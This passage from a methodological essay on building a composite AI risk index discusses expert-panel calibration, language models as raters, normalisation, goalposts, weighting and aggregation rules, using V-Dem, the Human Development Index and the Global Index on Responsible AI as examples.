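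V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg, has done more about this than anyone working on AI risk. It measures democracy using ratings from over 4,200 country experts, with about five for each country and year. One question asks how free citizens are from political killings, on an anchored scale from 0 to 4. Even so, one expert's "somewhat respected" may be another's "mostly respected". Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, start from the idea that each expert sees the truth with some error:

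perceived value = true value + error

An expert gives a 3 if the value she perceives falls between her personal cut-offs for a 3 and a 4. The model estimates the true values together with each expert's cut-offs and typical size of error. This allows it to correct for how strict each expert is and give more weight to experts who make smaller errors.

If a country's ratings are low, the ratings alone can't show whether its experts are strict or its government is bad. V-Dem therefore needs cases that experts on different countries have all rated. Some experts rate a second country, but few know enough to do so. Since 2016 V-Dem has also used anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries that any expert can rate. If one expert gives a vignette a 2 and another gives it a 3, the difference comes from the experts, because both read the same description.

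The model's results look sensible in that they clearly separate the Netherlands under Nazi occupation from the Netherlands in peacetime, whereas plain averages give overlapping margins of error for the two. But the results depend on the model's starting assumptions. An earlier version pulled peacetime Dutch scores towards the middle of the scale, contrary to the raters' judgements, and the team had to change those assumptions. Some vignettes also worked poorly, and in 2018 V-Dem replaced the roughly one-fifth that experts had ranked least consistently.

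A panel of seven is too small for a model like this, but vignettes would suit an AI risk index well. A world-level index has only one real case a year, so there are few other ways to compare old and new panel members. The builders of the invented index could describe two or three imaginary years of rivalry and have every panel rate them alongside the real year.

### Selected panels and shared mistakes

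Correcting for how strictly each expert rates does not remove a bias that the whole panel shares. Saeri and colleagues could track responses for 826 of the people they invited, and only 163 of those completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves, which people who worry about AI are probably more likely to do. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The study also chose specialists over people with a record of accurate forecasts, although specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities.

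One way to check a panel's leaning is to survey a different group. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) announced a survey of national security professionals, in part because they and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language" about these risks. An index could report the two groups' answers separately before averaging them.

Experts also read the same papers and follow the same news, so they make some of the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, a panel of n experts is worth only this many independent ones:

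n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3 (an illustrative value), a panel of seven gives as much information as 2.5 independent experts, and a panel of 272 gives as much as 3.3. No panel, however large, can exceed 3.33. A narrow interval around a large panel's average can therefore make the average seem more reliable than it is. V-Dem's model doesn't solve this problem, because it mainly compares raters with each other.

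### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's "classical model" weights experts by how well they answer calibration questions, which come from their own field and have true answers that the experts don't know but the analysts will. Experts give ranges as well as best guesses for both these and the questions of interest. An expert scores well for statistical accuracy if, for example, about nine in ten true values fall inside her 90% ranges, and for information if her ranges are narrow. Her weight is based on the product of the two scores, and is zero if her accuracy score is below a cut-off.

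In such tests, fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate, according to *Expert Elicitation*. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used the same studies to compare Cooke's weights with equal ones. Cooke's weights did better in 32 of the 33 studies when they were scored on the same questions used to set them. In a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored them on the rest. Cooke's weights then did better in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

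Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of accuracy and information. They were less accurate, but their ranges were about twice as informative. That trade-off is questionable for a risk index, since a range that is too narrow can do more damage than one that is too wide. The evidence on central estimates is more encouraging. *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the data to 530 experts and 580 questions and found that performance weights improved these estimates too. Cooke, who developed the method, co-wrote both evaluations.

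A panel of AI experts could answer calibration questions about next year's test scores or incident counts, but nobody knows whether people who answer those well are also good at judging the chance of a catastrophe. The method also can't score a rating such as 4 for rivalry, because there will never be a true value to compare it with.

### Language models as raters

Experts are scarce and expensive, so index builders will be tempted to ask a language model for judgements. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists simulated experts as a possible replacement for or supplement to human ones, and advises using them in a structured process such as Delphi.

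Denney and DiGiuseppe gave three current models only a country's name and asked them to reproduce V-Dem's 2023 scores on 53 indicators for 171 countries. The average correlations with V-Dem were 0.68 for JEV, a commercial classifier, 0.63 for OpenAI's low-cost GPT-6 Luna and 0.59 for the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-4o, a much older model, had also reached 0.63. The scores were public before the newer models were trained, so their results may partly reflect memorisation. All the models did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year, which are the ones a yearly risk index has to detect. The test didn't include the strongest models, which might do better.

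Models do much better when they are given the evidence. When GPT-6 Luna rated British party manifestos sentence by sentence, its average ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.98 on economic policy and 0.95 on social policy. It therefore seems realistic to have models score company safety documents first and people check the scores.

Language models can also be strict or lenient raters. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) found that GPT-4o rated about 80% of countries as less democratic than V-Dem's experts did, while Llama 3.1 rated 97% of them as more democratic. Averaging the two models' ratings cancelled most of the error, but only because the models happened to err in opposite directions. Both differed most from the experts' ratings on the countries where the experts themselves disagreed most, which is where someone building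 an index would most want help.

Ten simulated experts from one model probably share most of their errors, so ten may give little more information than one. For an index of AI companies, using GPT-6 Luna would also create a conflict of interest, because the model would be grading its developer, OpenAI, and OpenAI's competitors.

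## Putting unlike variables on one scale

The invented index has one indicator in hours, one in incidents and two in ratings from 1 to 5. Normalisation puts them on a common scale, but different methods give different scores for the same data. The handbook by the OECD and the European Commission shows this with the average years of schooling in 23 countries. Finland had 10 years, Singapore and Slovenia had the fewest at 7.1, and the United States had the most at 12.

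| Method | Formula | Finland's score |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max | (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | 0.59 |
| Z-score | (value − mean) / standard deviation | 0.26 |
| Rank | position, counting from the bottom | 15 of 23 |
| Distance to a target | value / target (here, the leading country) | 0.83 |
| Category | fixed points for the band the value falls in | 60 of 100 |
| Min–max after logarithms | (log value − log lowest) / (log highest − log lowest) | 0.65 |

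(The last row is an added calculation from the same data.)

### What each method keeps and loses

**Min–max** scores each case by its position between the lowest and highest values. The Human Development Index uses this method, with goalposts in place of those two values. Min–max is easy to explain and preserves the relative size of the gaps between cases, but every score depends on the two values that set the ends of the scale. *Step 4 Normalisation* (Domínguez-Torreiro, 2023), a training course for index builders, applies it to long-term unemployment in the EU, with low unemployment scoring high. Greece's rate of 7.7% set the bottom of the scale, so a country with the average rate of 2.15% scored 0.77 out of 1.

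Some index builders limit extreme values before scaling. The Environmental Sustainability Index, for example, lowers any value above the 97.5th percentile to that percentile. This makes sense if extreme values are probably errors, but in a risk index the worst year on record may be the most informative.

**Z-scores** measure how many standard deviations a value lies above or below the mean. They suit indicators with very different spreads, because every indicator ends up with a standard deviation of 1. But a score of zero means the value is average, which isn't necessarily safe. If every year in a decade were dangerous, some years would still get reassuring negative scores. A world-level index also starts with too few years of data for a stable mean or standard deviation.

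**Ranks** are immune to outliers because they discard the size of every gap. In the schooling data, Hungary ranks one place above Austria and the Netherlands one place above Belgium, but the first gap is 0.7 years of schooling and the second is 0.1. AI capability tends to set a new record every year, so ranking the years by capability would show little more than their chronological order.

**Distance to a target** works well when people have agreed on a target, such as the Kyoto Protocol's 8% cut in emissions for the EU, but it doesn't control how widely the scores spread. When Domínguez-Torreiro divided each EU country's employment rate by the highest one, the scores ran only from 0.78 to 1. The same method gave long-term unemployment scores from 0 to 0.94, so unemployment would dominate an average of the two. A target for AI capability would also be hard to define.

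**Categories** avoid false precision, which is useful when the evidence is rough, but a small difference across a cutoff can affect the score more than a larger difference within a category. The OECD handbook gives 60 points to both Finland, with 10 years of schooling, and Sweden, with 11.4, but 80 to Canada, with 11.6.

**Logarithms** transform the data before another method scales them, so that each doubling adds the same number of points, wherever it starts. This suits values that grow exponentially or range from tiny to huge. Benin's income, for example, scores 0.550 on UNDP's logarithmic scale but would score 0.049 on a linear one, which would cut its Human Development Index from 0.515 to 0.231. Logarithms also heavily penalise values close to zero, and zero itself has no logarithm, so the formula could not score a year without serious incidents.

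### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Which of these calculations make sense depends on what the original numbers mean.

On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. A four-star restaurant rating is better than a three-star one, but nobody has measured by how much. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so differences are meaningful but ratios are not. 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so 300 incidents are twice as many as 150.

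Distance to a target needs a ratio scale because it divides one value by another. The OECD handbook gives an example index of temperature and humidity in which one country's score rises over a year if temperatures are in Celsius but falls if they are in Fahrenheit. The changes are tiny, but the choice of units shouldn't affect their direction. Min–max and z-scores avoid this problem because they give the same result in either unit.

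The invented index's ratings are ordinal, so a 4 for rivalry means only that the panel judged it worse than a 3. Averaging the ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. If a 4 meant that governments restrict each other's access to chips and a 5 meant that they threaten to bomb each other's data centres, the last step would be far larger than the first. Domínguez-Torreiro warns that without equal steps, means and variances become "numerical operations instead of meaningful statistics".

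Applied strictly, that rule would forbid a great many indices, as well as the grade-point average. The OECD handbook itself concedes that measurement on even an interval scale is "all too rare in social sciences". A more practical response is to state the assumption and check how much depends on it. Builders can also write the rubric so that the steps are as even as possible, or use a model like V-Dem's, which estimates where each expert's cut-offs lie. Within a panel, the median avoids part of the problem because it needs only the order of the ratings. But it doesn't help to combine a rating with a number of hours. (There is a theorem about which averages are meaningful on which scales.)

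Risk may not be proportional to a variable, even one measured on a ratio scale. An AI that can complete 32-hour tasks isn't necessarily four times as dangerous as one that can complete only 8-hour tasks.

### Scoring the invented example

Suppose the invented index uses min–max normalisation with fixed goalposts of 1 and 64 hours for capability and 100 and 500 for incidents. Ratings convert to scores in even steps, from 0 for a rating of 1 to 100 for a rating of 5. The scores below are also invented.

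| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, linear scale | 1.6 | 11.1 | 49.2 |
| Capability, logarithmic scale | 16.7 | 50 | 83.3 |
| Incidents | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Safeguards gap | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Rivalry | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| **Equal-weight average, linear capability** | 30.4 | 40.3 | 44.8 |
| **Equal-weight average, logarithmic capability** | 34.2 | 50 | 53.3 |

In Year 2, for example, the linear capability score is (8 − 1) / (64 − 1), or 11.1%. The logarithmic score is 50%, because 8 hours is three doublings of one hour and 64 hours is six.

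The index rises every year in both versions, but its growth slows more sharply with logarithms. The logarithmic version rises by 15.8 points and then by 3.3, while the linear version rises by 9.9 and then by 4.5.

The choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale should depend on whether each doubling of task length adds about the same amount of danger. UNDP uses the logarithm of income because extra income does less for people who already have plenty. For AI, later doublings could matter more than earlier ones. If the worst misuse requires projects that take a skilled person weeks, going from one hour to two hardly matters, while going from 32 to 64 might matter a lot, and a linear scale would be closer to the truth. Exponential growth in capability is a good reason to plot it on a logarithmic chart, but it doesn't show that risk rises linearly with the logarithm.

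### Fixed and moving goalposts

The goalposts of 1 and 64 hours are a choice. Builders who want to avoid choosing goalposts often use the lowest and highest values observed so far. On a logarithmic scale, capability would then score 0 in Year 1, 50 in Year 2 and 100 in Year 3.

If AI can complete tasks of 128 hours in Year 4, that becomes the new maximum, so Year 2 drops to 33.3 and Year 3 to 66.7. Nothing about those years has changed, but any previously quoted scores for them are now wrong. The OECD handbook says that builders who use such bounds must recalculate the old scores whenever new data shift them. The latest record will also always score 100, however much it exceeds the previous one.

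Fixed goalposts avoid this, so they suit an index meant to show a trend. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world's score on the Human Development Index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, about a fifth of the typical yearly gain before 2020. This comparison makes sense only if the same goalposts apply to every year.

The goalposts are difficult to justify. UNDP gives a reason for each in its 2025 edition. The floor for life expectancy is 20 years because no country fell below that in the twentieth century. The ceiling for expected schooling is 18 years because a master's degree takes roughly that long. Some goalposts involve a value judgement. UNDP sets the life expectancy goalposts five years higher for women than for men in its separate index of gender gaps, because women have a biological advantage. So if men and women in a country lived equally long, women would get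 the lower score.

Values can also exceed a fixed ceiling. On the invented index's scale, 128 hours scores 116.7 out of 100. The builders could respond in several ways, but each has drawbacks.

Index designers could cap a variable's score at 100. UNDP does this for income, where nine countries, including Norway and Singapore, were above the $75,000 ceiling in 2023. UNDP can defend the cap because it doesn't want income above the ceiling to raise a country's score. For AI, capability beyond the ceiling may be what people fear, and a capped index would stop responding to it.

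The builders could leave the score at 116.7, which is honest but odd, and lets one indicator pull the average up without limit. Or they could raise the ceiling and recalculate every year's score. If the new ceiling were 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time work, capability would score 10, 30 and 50 in the first three years, and the equal-weight averages would become 32.5, 45 and 45. The average would no longer rise from Year 2 to Year 3, because the builders had raised the ceiling to make room for future models.

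With wider goalposts (the minimum and maximum values used to scale an indicator), each doubling of task length adds 10 points to the capability score instead of 16.7. This has much the same effect as cutting the indicator's weight. Builders who work from forecasts can at least set the maximum from the range they expect a trend to cover. A capability test marked out of 100% has a natural maximum, but models may reach it while still improving.

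The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which rates how 135 countries govern AI, uses different kinds of bounds for different variables. It scales AI policy scores against the theoretical maximum of 22 points, but scales data from outside sources, such as cybersecurity ratings, against the worst and best countries in the sample. A country's normalised policy score therefore changes only when its own policy evidence does, whereas its normalised cybersecurity score can fall because the leading country improved. The country with the worst cybersecurity rating also always scores 0, even if all 135 are well protected.

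The choice of normalisation method may not matter much when ranking many countries. An audit of the index recalculated the ranks with alternatives including z-scores and different bounds. As long as the audit kept arithmetic averages, switching between linear methods had a small effect compared with changing the weights. An index of the whole world produces no ranks, so its main result is the change from one year to the next. In the invented example, that change is small enough for a new ceiling to erase.

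### Coding the ratings

The even steps of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 are an assumption too. Other codings preserve the order of the ratings equally well. With the original goalposts and the logarithmic scale for capability, they give these averages:

| Points for ratings 1 to 5 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 30, 60, 100 | 40 | 45.8 | +5.8 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | 53.3 | +3.3 |
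| 0, 40, 70, 90, 100 | 60 | 60.8 | +0.8 |
| 0, 40, 80, 90, 100 | 65 | 60.8 | −4.2 |

Between Year 2 and Year 3, rivalry worsened from 3 to 4 and the safeguards gap improved from 3 to 2. These changes cancel out if the steps on the scale are equal. The first coding makes the step from 3 to 4 larger than the step from 2 to 3, so the worse rivalry outweighs the better safeguards. The last two codings make the step from 2 to 3 larger, so the change in safeguards counts for more, and in the bottom row the total score falls instead of rising.

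The first coding would suit a rubric whose top ratings describe an emergency, and the third would suit one that mainly distinguishes having no problem from having one. The written descriptions of each rating might show which coding is right, but the panel's ratings can't, so builders should choose the coding when they write the rubric, before they see any results. The comparison between Year 1 and Year 3 doesn't depend on this choice. The two ratings swap places, from 4 and 2 to 2 and 4, so the average rises by 19.2 points under every coding.

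Adeleke and colleagues faced a similar choice when they rated national systems for exchanging data. Their lookup table runs from 0 for no system to 16 for one that is fully implemented, covers all sectors and is open to government, civil society and business. Moving a system from pilot to full implementation earns 8 points, extending it from one sector to all sectors earns 4, and admitting one more group of users earns 1. Most people would probably agree with that order of importance, but the ratio of 8 to 4 to 1 is much harder to defend and affects the score just as much.

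### A common range without a common unit

Equal scores don't show that the conditions they measure are equally dangerous. In the invented index's second year, all four indicators score 50. For capability, that means AI can complete eight-hour tasks; for incidents, that there were 300 in a year; and for the other two, that a panel chose the middle rating.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, analyse failure modes by tracing how AI could lead to catastrophe and which barriers would have to fail. They describe AI systems by variables such as capability, autonomy and access to the outside world. They write that scaling these variables from 0 to 1 would be "a schematic normalization, not a shared empirical scale". It would not show that one variable can substitute for another, or what weight each should have. They also write the gap between AI's capability and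 society's capacity to control it as a subtraction, but treat this as shorthand, because neither quantity has an agreed measure and a numerical difference would need both in the same units.

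## Setting the weights

In the invented index, with capability on its logarithmic scale and equal weights, the risk score rises from 50 in Year 2 to 53.3 in Year 3. Suppose the builders decide that weak safeguards matter twice as much as each of the other dimensions, so they give the safeguards gap a weight of 0.4 and the other three dimensions 0.2 each. Year 2 still scores 50, because all four of its indicators are 50, but Year 3 scores 47.7, so the risk score now falls between the two years on the same data.

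| Dimension | Change in score, Year 2 to Year 3 | Effect on total, equal weights | Effect on total, safeguards gap doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | +33.3 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Incidents | −20 | −5 | −4 |
| Safeguards gap | −25 | −6.3 | −10 |
| Rivalry | +25 | +6.3 | +5 |
| **Total** | | **+3.3** | **−2.3** |

If the other dimensions share the remaining weight equally, the direction changes once the safeguards gap has more than about 34% of the weight. Few people could confidently say that the right weight is 30% rather than 38%.

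### Weights as trade-offs

The weights are easier to judge when translated back into the original units. One step on the rivalry rating is worth 25 points, and so are 100 serious incidents a year. With equal weights, then, 100 fewer incidents make up for a one-step worsening in rivalry. Doubling the length of task that AI can complete is worth 16.7 points, or about 67 incidents. With the heavier weight on safeguards, a one-step improvement in them makes up for 200 extra incidents.

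Expressed this way, the weights show how much of one harm the index's builders would accept in exchange for less of another, and readers can disagree without knowing any statistics. Someone who thinks that a one-step rise in rivalry makes war noticeably more likely would presumably want incidents to fall by far more than 100 in return.

The goalposts also affect these rates. For example, raising the capability ceiling to 1,024 hours cuts the value of a doubling from 67 incidents to 40, so builders should fix the goalposts before setting the weights.

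In *Weighting methods*, a training course for index builders, Kovacic gives weights two meanings: the relative importance of the components and the trade-off between them. Many problems with weights arise because index builders ask experts about importance and then use their answers as trade-offs.

### Where weights come from

Equal weights are the usual default. They are easy to explain and make it harder to accuse the builders of favouring a particular concern. They are the norm in indices of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, according to *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe’s Sustainable Development Goal performance*, partly because the goals are supposed to be indivisible. But equal weights for indicators can produce unequal weights for dimensions. In that assessment, 57 of the 166 indicators concern the environment, which therefore gets 34% of the total weight. Likewise, adding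 two more incident databases to an AI index raises the weight of incidents, perhaps without the builder noticing. Weighting the dimensions first and then the indicators within each one avoids this.

In a points budget, each expert divides 100 points among the dimensions, and the average allocation becomes the weights. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has an index weighted this way, while the Future of Life Institute lets reviewers weight the evidence within a domain as they like. A points budget is quick, and it makes experts take points from one dimension to add them to another. However, the question "how many points does rivalry deserve?" leaves out incidents and goalposts, so an expert can answer it without considering any trade-off.

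In pairwise comparison, best known through the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare two dimensions at a time. If an expert judges rivalry three times as important as incidents, and incidents twice as important as capability, the weights are 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. The expert also compares rivalry with capability directly. These judgements imply a ratio of six, so an answer far from six reveals an inconsistency that a points budget would not show. The drawback is the number of comparisons, which rises from 6 for four dimensions to 666 for 37 indicators.

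Principal component analysis sets weights from the data instead of leaving the decision to people. It finds the weighted combination of indicators that varies most across the cases, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. *Weights*, a chapter on index methodology, defends the technique as a way to reduce experts' subjective bias and gives each component a weight equal to the share of variance it explains.

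But this calculation uses only how the indicators vary together, and takes no account of harm. Suppose an AI index contained five capability tests that rise together and one measure of biosecurity that moves independently. The main component would be close to an average of the five tests, and biosecurity would count for little, however many lives depended on it. In the invented index, the main component would even give the safeguards gap a negative weight, because the gap narrowed while capability and rivalry rose. Worse safeguards would then lower the risk score. Three years of data are also far too few for the technique. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, add that such weights are hard to interpret and communicate. They cite the Product Market Regulation Index, whose builders replaced such weights with something simpler.

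Another data-driven method gives each country or company its own weights, chosen to make its score as high as possible relative to the others. *An Introduction to ‘Benefit of the Doubt’ Composite Indicators* presents this as a way around experts' disagreement over the right weights. The results also don't depend on the units of measurement, so builders can skip normalisation. Another advantage is diplomatic, since a country that still scores badly can't blame the weights.

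For a risk index, choosing the weights that make each company look best is a serious fault. An AI company with excellent public reports and poor security would have nearly all its weight placed on the reports. Builders can reduce the problem by limiting the weights. *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* does this with data envelopment analysis (DEA), the technique behind the method, to combine 16 indicators for 393 municipalities. Builders who care more about the public than about the companies could instead use the permitted weights that make each company look worst.

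Finally, builders can set each dimension's weight by estimating how much expected harm rises when that dimension moves from its bottom goalpost to its top one and the others stay fixed. If the full move in rivalry adds twice as much expected harm as the full move in incidents, rivalry gets twice the weight. This approach ties the weights to what the index is supposed to measure and treats them as trade-offs from the start.

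There are hardly any estimates of how much each dimension affects harm. Regression can supply them for frequent harms such as road deaths, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to analyse, so they would have to come from experts. MIT's survey gives a chance of catastrophe for each of 24 risks, but not how far that chance would fall if rivalry eased by one step. The effects may also not be additive. If capability does more damage when rivalry is high, no single weight for capability is correct. Even so, asking experts for rough estimates of these effects seems better than asking them to rate importance, because they have to say what they think would happen.

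### Stated weight and actual influence

Suppose an index averages two uncorrelated indicators with equal weights. One indicator's scores have a standard deviation of 20 and the other's have a standard deviation of 5. Each indicator's share of the variance of the total is:

share of indicator i = wi²·si² / (w1²·s1² + w2²·s2²)

where w is the weight and s the standard deviation. The first indicator contributes 0.25 × 400 = 100 and the second 0.25 × 25 = 6.25, so the first accounts for 94% of the variance. A ranking by this index would be almost a ranking by the first indicator alone. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would equalise the two shares, but one point on the second indicator would then offset four points on the first. Builders can choose the trade-off or the influence, but not both.

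Correlation between indicators makes the gap between weight and influence harder to see. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli imagine a dean who rates academics on publications, teaching and administrative work, with equal weights and equal spreads. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and neither correlates with publications, those two each have a squared correlation of 0.66 with the total, while publications have only 0.23. Whatever makes people good at both teaching and administration counts twice. An AI index with separate indicators for test scores, task length and computing power would count general progress in AI three times, because it drives all three. If the only other indicator were the safeguards gap, equal weights would give general progress up to 75% of the index.

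Paruolo and colleagues measured each indicator's influence in six published indices by its correlation ratio, the share by which the variance of the total would fall, on average, if that indicator stayed fixed. They estimated it by fitting a curve to a plot of the total against the indicator. In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) applied the same measure to three more indices, and also separated the influence an indicator has by itself from the influence that comes from its correlation with the others. The table shows some of the results, with the influences in each index rescaled to add up to 100%. The first three rows come from the 2011 study.

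| Index | Component | Stated weight | Actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index 2009 | Life expectancy | 33% | 25% |
| Human Development Index 2009 | School enrolment | 11% | 25% |
| Times Higher Education university ranking 2008 | Teacher–student ratio | 20% | 9% |
| Resource Governance Index | Reporting practices | 40% | 30% |
| Resource Governance Index | Safeguards and quality controls | 20% | 28% |
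| Good Country Index | International peace and security | 14% | 2% |
| Water Retention Index | Slope of the land | 20% | 31% |
| Water Retention Index | Percolation to groundwater | 20% | 10% |

In the 2009 Human Development Index, life expectancy had three times the weight of enrolment but about the same influence on the index. All four indicators correlated strongly, so each ranked the countries in much the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". Weights can also match influence, as in the 2010 version, where the three equally weighted dimensions had nearly equal influence.

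Negative correlations are a bigger problem. The Sustainable Society Index gave "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" the same weight, but holding the first fixed would cut the variance of the total by about two-thirds, and holding the second fixed by less than a tenth. The invented index is a more extreme case, because its scores for the safeguards gap and rivalry add up to 100 in all three years. With equal weights, their changes cancel exactly, so half of the weight has no effect on the trend, which depends entirely on capability and incidents.

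Changing the weights often can't fix the mismatch. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would give five of the indices their intended balance of influence, and in four cases the only solution included negative weights. For the Resource Governance Index, which rates how 58 countries govern oil, gas and mining, Becker and colleagues found that reporting practices would need a weight of 130% and safeguards −46%, so a country would lose points for better safeguards. When they allowed only positive weights, almost all the weight went to reporting practices, because that component already carried most of the information in the other three. The five indicators in the Water Retention Index barely correlate, so weights between 10% and 29% were enough to give them equal influence.

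Low influence isn't always a fault, though. If every AI company protected its models from theft equally well, that indicator would have no influence on a ranking of companies, but it should still keep its weight in case one company's protection weakened. Low influence is more worrying in the Good Country Index, where peace and security has a seventh of the weight but almost no effect on which country comes first, because it correlates negatively with the other components. Rivalry could have similarly little effect in an AI index that ranks countries. It is sensible to set weights as trade-offs, leave them unadjusted, and publish each dimension's actual influence beside them.

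### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI combines several of these methods. Of its 38 indicators, 37 are grouped in a grid of five dimensions and three "pillars", or kinds of evidence, and the other is a penalty.

The dimensions are trust and safety, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and governments' use of AI in public services. The AI policy pillar has 17 indicators, the civil society engagement pillar has five, and the enabling conditions pillar, which includes the rule of law and cybersecurity, has 15. Researchers in each country gathered the evidence for the first two pillars, and the third uses existing international datasets.

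Adeleke and colleagues average the indicators in each cell of the grid and then combine the three pillars within each dimension, with weights of 60% for AI policy, 10% for civil society and 30% for enabling conditions. A country with pillar scores of 80, 40 and 50 gets:

0.6 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 67

Equal weights would give it 56.7. The average of the five dimension scores, each with equal weight, is the country's raw total.

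The 60/10/30 split goes back to an exercise for the first edition, in which members of the core team divided 100 points among the pillars, considering their relevance to outcomes and policy and the quality of the data. They gave 80% to government frameworks and actions and 20% to non-state actors. Adeleke and colleagues write that the new weights keep the same logic, but the exercise supports them only loosely. The team gave no points to enabling conditions, which the first edition used to adjust the other scores, so the exercise provides no basis for their 30% weight. The ratio of government to non-state weight has also risen from 4:1 to 6:1.

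The stated reasons for the low weight on civil society are that its influence on policy is indirect and that the data are less comparable across countries. Poor data are a weak reason to treat six points of civil society engagement as worth one point of policy, and would be better handled by reporting a wider margin of error. According to the index's statistical audit, better data is expected to allow a higher weight in future, which would change scores even in countries where nothing else had changed.

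The main assumption behind the weights is that government policy is the primary driver of responsible AI outcomes. The index doesn't measure outcomes, so its data can't test this. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a framework was active. This is some reason to doubt that frameworks drive outcomes as strongly as the 60% weight implies, although the policy pillar also gives points for government programmes.

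Equal weights inside the cells also have odd results. A country's policy on AI safety and security makes up 3% of its raw total (0.2 × 0.6 / 4), because trust and safety has four policy indicators. The share of its electricity from low-carbon sources also makes up 3% (0.2 × 0.3 / 2), because it is one of two enabling conditions for ethics and sustainability. When the auditors left out one indicator at a time, removing low-carbon electricity changed the ranking most. They also found that fairness and non-discrimination correlated at 0.93 with its dimension, against 0.70 for environmental impact, and suggested that different weights could have made these correlations more even. The team kept equal weights because they are simpler to communicate.

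The final indicator covers governments' own use of "unacceptable risk" AI, such as social scoring or biometric surveillance. Researchers found credible evidence of it in 35 countries. One documented case multiplies the country's total by 0.96, two by 0.93, three by 0.91, and four or more by 0.90. This is meant to stop good policies from fully offsetting documented misuse, but the penalty is small. A country with a raw total of 67 and four cases still gets 60.3, ahead of a country with a raw total of 60 and no cases. The fourth case lowers the multiplier by only 0.01, and further cases don't lower it at all.

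The penalty also counts every case equally, however severe, so a discriminatory benefits system lowers a government's score as much as an AI weapon used in war. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may not capture the scale or severity of misuse, and that a country committing serious violations may still score relatively well. Because it depends on public evidence, a government that keeps journalists and campaigners away from its surveillance programme may avoid the penalty altogether.

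## Combining the scores into a total

In the invented index, all four dimensions score 50 in Year 2. In Year 3, capability scores 83.3, rivalry 75, incidents 30 and the safeguards gap 25. Even with equal weights, the total can rise or fall between the two years, depending on the aggregation rule.

| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add the four scores and divide by 4) | 34.2 | 50 | 53.3 |
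| Geometric mean (multiply them and take the fourth root) | 28.1 | 50 | 46.5 |
| Reversed geometric mean (subtract each score from 100, take the geometric mean, subtract that from 100) | 40.5 | 50 | 61.5 |
| Maximum (take the highest score) | 75 | 50 | 83.3 |

The rules differ in how much compensation they allow. Suppose the rivalry score in Year 2 rises from 50 to 75 and only a fall in incidents can bring the total back to 50. Under the arithmetic mean, the incident score must fall to 25, which means 200 incidents instead of 300. Under the geometric mean, it must fall only to 33.3, or 233 incidents. Under the reversed geometric mean, it must fall to 0, or 100 incidents, and under the maximum no fall is enough.

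For risk scores, the geometric mean allows more compensation than the arithmetic mean, because it is pulled towards low scores and a low score means low risk. It is known for limiting compensation because low scores are bad in most other indices.

With the maximum, a low score on one dimension cannot compensate for a high score on another, but every dimension except the worst is ignored. The maximum makes Year 1 look riskier than Year 2 because safeguards were poor in Year 1, although AI could complete only two-hour tasks that year. If incidents had risen to 400 in Year 3 instead of falling to 220, the maximum for that year would still be 83.3.

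Builders can also choose an intermediate method, the power mean, which raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 it is the arithmetic mean, as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. With p = 2, Year 3 scores 59.4. The choice of p is hard to justify, and it sets the amount of compensation for every pair of dimensions at once.

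### The Human Development Index's change of rule

The Human Development Index switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010. The change makes little difference to Benin, whose 2023 score is 0.515 instead of 0.525. Rodríguez (2010), then head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the switch in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. A gain in health now counts for more in a less healthy country, whereas before it counted the same in every country. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, add that geometric means penalise unequal scores and handle changes of scale better.

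The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected to the trade-offs that came with the new rule. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra income would keep a country's score unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. The amount was $0.51 per person per year in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries, a difference of more than 17,000-fold, although average incomes differed only 460-fold. A poor country whose healthcare system collapsed could therefore still improve its score with a little economic growth.

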